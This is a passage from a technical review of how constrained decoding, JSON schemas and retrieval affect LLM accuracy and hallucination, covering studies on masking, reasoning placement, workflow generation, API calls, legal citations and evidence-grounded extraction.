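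The proof covers formats with a finite number of possible outputs, so it doesn't apply to a schema that includes a free-text field with no length limit. It is about what any such model could compute in principle, and doesn't predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

Banerjee and colleagues gave nine open models word problems with variables in place of numbers and asked for a formula. When the models had to answer without writing steps, masking lowered their scores by at most 1 point and raised them by as much as 5. Letting them write steps, without masking, raised the scores of eight of the nine by 1 to 9 points. CRANE, the researchers' proposed method, lets the model write freely and applies the mask only between two markers that enclose the formula. Models scored 2 to 10 points higher with CRANE than when they wrote steps without masking, partly because fewer of the formulas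 contained syntax errors.

If models only recalled their answers, removing the written steps should have made little difference to accuracy. The losses here are modest, but we would expect them if the models were using the steps to work out their answers.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that had to answer in a single field. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81, it gave 27. The right answer is 14, but 27 is the value of 2x − 1, so the model may have completed the first step and had nowhere to write the next.

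### Whether the prompt or the masking causes the loss

A developer who wants JSON usually asks for it in the prompt and enforces it with a mask. Lee and colleagues separated the two by running the same prompts with and without masking. They used six open models, four commercial ones, and four formats (JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX).

For the open models, asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. On this evidence, better masking software could recover only a small part of the loss. About 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-form ones, and answers were most likely to go from right to wrong when their length changed a lot in either direction.

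Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a format. But when masking forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its score on competition mathematics fell by 59 points, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." The older GPT-5 nano didn't have this problem with the same prompt. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the newer model for constrained JSON and that this training didn't carry over to other formats.

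Reddy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about open models. On the same competition problems, describing a JSON format in the prompt lowered accuracy by at most 5.2 points, while masking lowered it by a further 9 to 28. Their schema had a field for steps, so a lack of room for reasoning can't explain the loss. They attribute it to low values of Z. Where a model would begin with a word like "Ok", it gives an opening brace very little probability. Each forced token moves the model further from the text it would otherwise have written, and its later output gets worse.

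But the same paper also reports how many answers were both right and in valid JSON, and by that measure the loss vanishes.

| Competition problems | Right, ordinary prompt | Right, prompt describes JSON | Right and valid, prompt describes JSON | Right and valid, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 40.4% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 27.0% | 28.6% |
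| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.0% | 47.6% |

Without masking, the 14B model solved 70.8% of the problems, but only 47.0% of its outputs were both right and usable by a program. Masking left that share almost unchanged but made nearly all the other outputs valid, so a program could no longer detect that they had failed.

Scoring may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Lee and colleagues found that matching answers as text missed correct ones written in different notation, which made the loss look bigger, so they had a model judge whether answers were equivalent. Reddy and colleagues may have had a similar problem. When a second step only had to convert a finished solution into JSON, between 16% and 27% of the correct solutions were marked wrong. Lost reasoning is unlikely to be the cause, because copying an answer takes no mathematics.

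Format may also affect accuracy less often than these papers suggest. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### Format, validity and reasoning constraints

"Constraint" covers rules that do quite different things, and Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, test three kinds separately:

- A **format constraint** fixes the structure, such as a JSON object with an "answer" field, but lets the answer be any text.
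- A **validity constraint** also rules out answers that can't be right given the question. For the last-letter task with four names, the answer must be exactly four letters.
- A **reasoning constraint** controls how the model reasons. The one they tested makes the model begin with "Let's think step by step".

They prove that the first two can't lower accuracy under certain conditions. Take a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning, and let P be the probability that the model then writes the correct answer. Masking divides the probability of each token in that answer by the value of Z at that step, so the new probability is

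P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

for an answer of T tokens. Each Z is a sum of probabilities and is at most 1, so the result is never below P. It is above P whenever the mask removes a token that the model might have chosen along the way.

The proof assumes that the constraint permits the correct answer and that the model gives some probability to at least one allowed token at every step. It also defines an answer as correct only if it is in the required format. The proof is therefore compatible with Reddy and colleagues' results, because most of the accuracy that masking seemed to destroy came from right answers in an unusable format. Valid outputs can still become less reliable. In the example with A and B, the chance of a right answer stays at 10%, but the share of valid outputs that are right falls from 92% to 10%.

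The assumption that the reasoning stays fixed is a strong one. If the mask applies from the first token, the model has to reason inside the format and may reason differently. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of constraining the reasoning can't be predicted in general. Accuracy would fall to zero if a rule excluded every good line of reasoning and would be perfect if it allowed only good ones, and real rules fall somewhere between.

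The experiments covered eleven open models with between 1.7 billion and 32 billion weights. Ten solved problems, and the eleventh extracted answers from some of the others' responses. The models reasoned freely and then gave an answer in JSON. On the last-letter task, the format constraint alone barely changed most models' scores. Adding the validity constraint raised scores by 1.0 to 17.4 points. Llama 3 8B gained the most, rising from 53.6% to 71.0%.

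Many of these gains came from fixing the last step. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, but gave the answer as "oya". When the format required four letters, it wrote "oyaa". On arithmetic problems, the constraint mostly changed the notation, such as "28.00" to "28". These changes help a program that needs an exact answer, but they don't show that the model reasoned any better.

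Some much larger gains are even weaker evidence about reasoning. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on school arithmetic rose from 0% to 86.7% when masking forced it to write its reasoning and answer in JSON. Without the mask, software could read only 0.2% of its outputs. Nguyen and colleagues counted an output as wrong if, for instance, the model had wrapped correct JSON in the marks that display it as a block of code, even though simple software could have removed those marks.

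The reasoning constraint raised some scores on school arithmetic by up to 2.5 points, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's score on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 62.2% to 55.6%. AIME has 30 problems a year, so this is a difference of two problems, averaged over nine runs. The scores varied by several points from run to run, so the loss could partly be chance.

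Accuracy can also fall when the constraint doesn't match the prompt. In a small test on film reviews, the prompt specified "Positive" or "Negative" as the answer, but the mask blocked both words and allowed only alternatives such as "Good" and "Bad". Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 85.8%.

The experiments support a narrower conclusion than the proof might suggest. They tested validity constraints mainly on letter puzzles, where the number of letters is known in advance, and used JSON with only one or two fields. All the models ran with their thinking mode off and, except on AIME, could write at most 600 tokens of reasoning, so the results don't show how constraints affect the strongest reasoning models.

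### Valid calendar entries with the wrong duration

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports what looks like a counterexample to the proof. Qwen2.5 1.5B had to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. When it was prompted for JSON without masking, all the outputs were valid and 91.5% were right. With masking, all were still valid, but only 48.0% were right. In nearly all the failures, only the duration was wrong. When asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, the model entered 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept.

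Masking alone shouldn't have caused this. If the model's free outputs were already valid, the mask had almost nothing to remove, and by the formula each valid output should have been at least as probable as before. Something else must have changed. Perhaps the decoding software was stricter than the validity check, for example by allowing only one field order or spacing style. Ray doesn't identify the cause, but found that another model's accuracy depended on which decoding software ran it, so a guarantee about ideal masking may not hold for a particular product.

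Ray's main experiment fits the proof better. Three models with fewer than 2 billion weights answered simple questions about arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. They were either asked for JSON or restricted by a mask that allowed only an answer field.

| | Request in the prompt | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Valid output | 61.5% | 100% |
| Right answer, in any form | 19.7% | 11.0% |
| Right and usable | 12.0% | 11.0% |
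| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |

The share of right and usable answers hardly changed, but the share of wrong answers that a program would accept rose by 39 percentage points. A company that checked only whether outputs were valid would think its system had improved. The effect differed between models. SmolLM2, which was poor at writing JSON without the mask, became more accurate with it.

### Where the model does its reasoning

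Ray compared three ways of getting a formatted answer from four small models. Accuracy was 26.8% when the format had only an answer field, 36.5% when it also had a field for a short explanation, and 40.7% when the model reasoned freely before putting its answer into JSON. Each model attempted only 20 questions of each type, so the difference between 36.5% and 40.7% is uncertain.

Nguyen and colleagues compared reasoning inside a field with two ways of reasoning freely. In one, the model reasons and then switches to constrained JSON within the same reply, a method that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) had proposed in January. In the other, a second call to a model converts the finished reasoning. All the scores below come from runs with format and validity constraints.

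| | Inside a JSON field | Free, then JSON in the same reply | Free, then a second call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, last letters | 2.0% | 71.0% | 71.3% |
| Qwen3 8B, last letters | 79.6% | 76.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, last letters | 88.9% | 92.8% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, arithmetic | 71.8% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, arithmetic | 90.9% | 91.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, arithmetic | 91.9% | 93.9% | 92.6% |

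Models usually did better when they could reason freely, but how much better depends heavily on the model and the task. Llama could barely do the letter task in JSON, while Qwen3 8B did best in JSON. Llama's score also shows the risk of judging a format by one model, since Kurt got 77% from a Llama 3 8B model on the same task in JSON, using a more detailed prompt and a solved example.

Lee and colleagues found that a second call significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons with open models and significantly lowered it in 2. Turning on a model's thinking mode, which has it write a hidden chain of thought before the formatted answer, helped in 43 and hurt in 11. A second call takes more time and roughly doubles the number of tokens. Switching within one reply added fewer than 15 tokens in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, but a developer needs control over the decoding to do it. If everything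 has to go into one JSON object, the schema can at least put the reasoning field before the answer field, so that the model works out an answer before giving it.

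## Combining document retrieval with a fixed output format

Some software needs a model to take facts from documents and put them in a fixed format, for example to record the date of each judgment in a court's archive. Retrieval and a schema together don't ensure that the date is right.

### Turning a request into a workflow

ServiceNow, which sells software for running office processes, built an early system that combined document retrieval with a fixed output format. Béchard and Marquez Ayala (2024) describe it in *Reducing hallucination in structured outputs via Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. A user writes in ordinary language what they want to automate, and a model writes a workflow in JSON. To log the time whenever a new issue arrives and copy the issue to another table, for example, the workflow needs a trigger that watches the "issue" table and two steps, "log" and "create_record".

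The main risk is that the model makes up the name of a step. ServiceNow has tens of thousands of possible steps, and customers add their own, so the full list won't fit in a prompt and no model could have learned all of it. If the model wrote "copy_issue" and no such step existed, the JSON would be valid but the workflow wouldn't run.

To prevent this, a retriever suggests steps and database tables that do exist. It is a small embedding model that compares the request with every step and table in the customer's system. Ordinary embedding models did this badly because they had learned to compare sentences with other sentences, not with pieces of JSON. Béchard and Marquez Ayala therefore trained one on about 15,000 pairs of requests and steps, and 1,500 pairs of requests and tables. Let D be 1 minus the cosine similarity of a pair. The training loss, which training tries to reduce, is

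- ½ × D² if the step belongs to the request
- ½ × max(0, ½ − D)² if it doesn't

Training therefore pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart until D reaches ½. This raised the share of needed steps among the retriever's top 15 suggestions from 42.5% to 74.3%.

The researchers then trained the language model on 2,867 workflows, with the suggestions placed before each request. In these examples, the suggestions always included the right names, except for very common steps, which the researchers expected the model to memorise. The model could therefore learn to copy names from the prompt.

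### What retrieval changed

Béchard and Marquez Ayala measured hallucination as the percentage of steps in each workflow that didn't exist, and did the same for tables. They tested the system on 157 requests typed by expert users. The results in the table are for a model with 7 billion weights.

| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Invented steps | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| Invented tables | 20.6% | 4.2% |
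| Trigger exactly right | 54.7% | 66.4% |
| Overlap with the expected steps | 66.9% | 67.2% |

Retrieval removed most of the invented names but barely improved how well the steps matched the expected ones. The model seems to have replaced many invented steps with real ones that the user didn't need. In one case, the retriever failed to suggest the step for sending a Slack message, so the model used a general notification instead. In another, the user asked the system to "try" something and handle any error, but the model left out the error-handling step.

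The system also worked on 1,132 workflows from five other deployments, where between 7% and 76% of the steps had not appeared in training. On average, it invented 1.8% of steps and 6.6% of tables. When the researchers withheld the suggestions, it invented 42.8% of tables but only 2.0% of steps.

The figure for steps understates how much retrieval helped. Without suggestions, the model mostly repeated steps it knew from training. In the largest of the five sets, it used 122 different step names, 37% of them invented, compared with 269 names, 9% of them invented, when it had suggestions. The model in this comparison had been trained with suggestions, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained without them would do.

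A better search would fix only some of the remaining errors. Marquez Ayala, Bechard and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tune an SLM or Prompt an LLM?*, tested a later version of the system with suggestions that always included every needed step. On a 100-point scale of similarity to the expected workflow, GPT-4o's outlines improved from 70.5 to 74.7, and those of ServiceNow's small model from 77.5 to 78.8. Most of the errors therefore came from how the models chose and arranged the steps. Some may not have been errors, because the score compares each outline with a single reference workflow and a request can have several good solutions.

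### Entries that exist and entries that are right

ServiceNow's models produced valid JSON because of their training, without masking. A mask that allowed only names from a catalogue could have prevented invented names but, as Béchard and Marquez Ayala point out, it would not identify which steps a request needs. *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026) similarly notes that a mask can restrict a model's product recommendations to items in a catalogue but can't guarantee that they are relevant.

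Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, measured how large this gap can be. They had open models write code that calls web services such as Slack and Google Calendar. Each call has to use an endpoint, a combination of a web address and a method such as GET or POST, that the service offers. Without help, the models invented 31% of endpoints on average and got 13% of the calls right. Masks built from the services' official specifications cut invented endpoints to zero, yet only 28% of the calls were right. The others could still use the wrong endpoint or the wrong values, or fail to run. (The averages leave out models that produced no working code.)

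Retrieval alone raised the share of correct calls to 22%. When the models were given the correct endpoint and had to write only the rest of the call, retrieval made almost no difference, because the models added unnecessary options from the documentation. For example, the documentation for every Asana endpoint lists a debugging setting, and the models often included it. Combining retrieval with masking produced the best score for any open model writing whole calls, 67%. But when the endpoint was given, the combination was 14% less accurate on average than masking alone.

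Large catalogues may need retrieval anyway. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the guide to its masking feature, gives a limit of 1,000 listed values per schema, far below the number of steps ServiceNow has. A developer could retrieve 15 candidates and set the mask to allow only those. But if the right step isn't among them, the masked model can't give the right answer, whereas an unrestricted model might still produce it from its training.

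### False references in Turkish legal documents

*Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2025) compares three masking programs: Outlines, XGrammar and LM Format Enforcer. Two open models received passages from Turkish legal documents and had to answer questions and cite the documents' identifiers in a fixed format. Some identifiers are more than 30 characters long, so they are easy to copy wrongly.

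The study describes its conditions as 0, 1 and 2 conversational turns. The turns were solved examples that the researchers put into the prompt as if they were earlier exchanges, so the results don't show how the systems behave in a long conversation with a user.

| False references | Outlines | XGrammar | LM Format Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B, no examples | 0.65% | 0.61% | 0.49% |
| one example | 0.32% | 0.41% | 0.73% |
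| two examples | 0.18% | 0.12% | 0.30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no examples | 3.20% | 3.08% | 3.06% |
| one example | 0.24% | 0.53% | 0.33% |
| two examples | 0.48% | 0.31% | 0.06% |

One example removed most of Llama's false references. Qwen made few without examples, and slightly more with one example when it used LM Format Enforcer. The paper's table contradicts its text, which describes LM Format Enforcer as the best throughout. The test with two examples had only 1,622 references, so the gap between false-reference rates of 0.06% and 0.48% is probably about seven references, which is too few to rank the programs.

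The results for format are harder to interpret. According to a blog post with the same title, Outlines produced the required structure about 93% of the time with one example and 97% with two. With one example, the rate was 78–93% for LM Format Enforcer and 60–78% for XGrammar. These rates are oddly low for software that blocks invalid tokens. The paper counts an answer as successful if it cites at least one right document and no false ones, so the blog post may be reporting that success rate instead. The blog post also puts the hallucination rate for Outlines without examples at 100%, though its own table gives no more than 3.2%.

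The safest conclusion is that examples helped. The study reports no results without masking, so it can't show whether masking reduced false references. A schema that allowed only the identifiers of the supplied documents would have prevented a model from inventing identifiers, but the model could still have cited the wrong document.

### A judgment without a date

Suppose a program has to extract the date of a judgment from a document that gives only the date of the court hearing, 12 March 2021. The developer could require a date, allow the field to be empty, or do that and also require a word-for-word quotation, which software looks up in the document.

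| Design | Prevents | Exposes | Invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date required | A missing or badly formatted date | Nothing | An invented date, or the hearing date |
| Date or empty | A badly formatted date | A gap, but not its cause | An empty field when the document does give the date |
| Date with checked quotation, or both empty | A badly formatted date | An invented quotation | A real quotation that doesn't support the date |

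If the output format requires a date, even a model that would have replied "the document doesn't say" has to write one. *PhantomFill* (2026) tested this by asking models questions that their input could not answer. When the schema had required fields and no way to decline, GPT-5.5 and all nine open models invented an answer every time. When every field also accepted "insufficient evidence", GPT-5.5 chose that every time. If a field accepts only a fixed list of substantive answers, any valid output is an invention, so the 100% rate reflects the schema more than the models. Instructions in the prompt were a poor remedy, since they made no difference to four of six models when the fields were required.

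OpenAI requires every field to be present but lets developers allow "null", meaning no value. Its guide warns that a model will always try to follow the schema and may hallucinate if the input is unrelated to the schema. Allowing null lets the model indicate that there is no date to report, but it can still wrongly fill in the hearing date, or leave the field empty because it overlooked a date.

Two benchmarks released in 2026, both called ExtractBench, score these mistakes. February's *ExtractBench* (2026) counts a missed value as an omission and a value that isn't in the source as a hallucination. July's *ExtractBench* (2026) gives credit for a correct null and penalises an invented value, but when the document does contain a date, it penalises null as much as a wrong date. A model that detects a date but can't read it therefore loses nothing by guessing, which is the same incentive that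 Kalai and colleagues found in accuracy scores.

**Date with a checked quotation.** If the model invents the quotation "Decided on 4 May 2021", the software won't find it in the document and can reject the answer. But the software will find "heard on 12 March 2021", so the hearing date can pass as the date of judgment. A person or another program still has to check that the quotation gives the date of judgment. A developer could use a mask to force the model to copy its quotation from the document. That would make invented quotations impossible, but a model with no suitable words to copy might copy irrelevant ones, and the software would no longer detect a problem.

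### How well checks against the source work

Wang (2026), in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, collected facts about tropical plants and animals using a model that could choose only from permitted values, had to quote its source, and could leave a field empty. Of 10.8 million possible entries, it left 37.5% empty. Software rejected 9.5% because the quotation wasn't in the source, but only 0.09% for breaking the rules on permitted fields and values. Checking values against a list would therefore have missed nearly all the entries that the quotation check caught.

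A later audit checked the stored entries that included a quotation and found the quotation in the source for only 90% of them. The software should already have removed the other 10%. Another language model had written the source texts, so even an accurate quotation could repeat a false statement.

Current models copy quotations accurately but often quote too little. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 medical questions and gave them sections of clinical guidelines to quote. Claude Opus 5 provided a word-for-word quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but another model judged that the quotations fully supported only 37.1% and at least partly supported 97.7%. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. The guidelines therefore supported most of the claims, but a doctor often couldn't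 have fully confirmed them from the model's quotations alone.

Legal citations are easier to check because they have standard numbers. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V3 extract the legal questions and citations from Italian tax judgments. Software then searched the judgment for each citation by its wording, its standard identifier, or its number and year. In 50 judgments checked by experts, this cut the share of invented citations from 11.7% to 0.9%, but also removed 7 of the 233 valid ones. The two invented citations that passed the check had a number and year that appeared in the judgment, but named the wrong court or authority.

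The schema may have led the model to invent some of the citations. It had a category for general legal principles, which contained 20 of the 31 invented citations. Of those, 12 were phrases from the judgment that weren't legal principles, and the other 8 were real principles that the judgment didn't cite. Piccioli and colleagues warn that a rigid schema can lead a model to fill in elements that a document doesn't contain.

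Even after the check, the experts considered only about 73% of the citations relevant to the legal question they were attached to. Most of the others did appear in the judgment, so looking them up there could not have shown that they were irrelevant.
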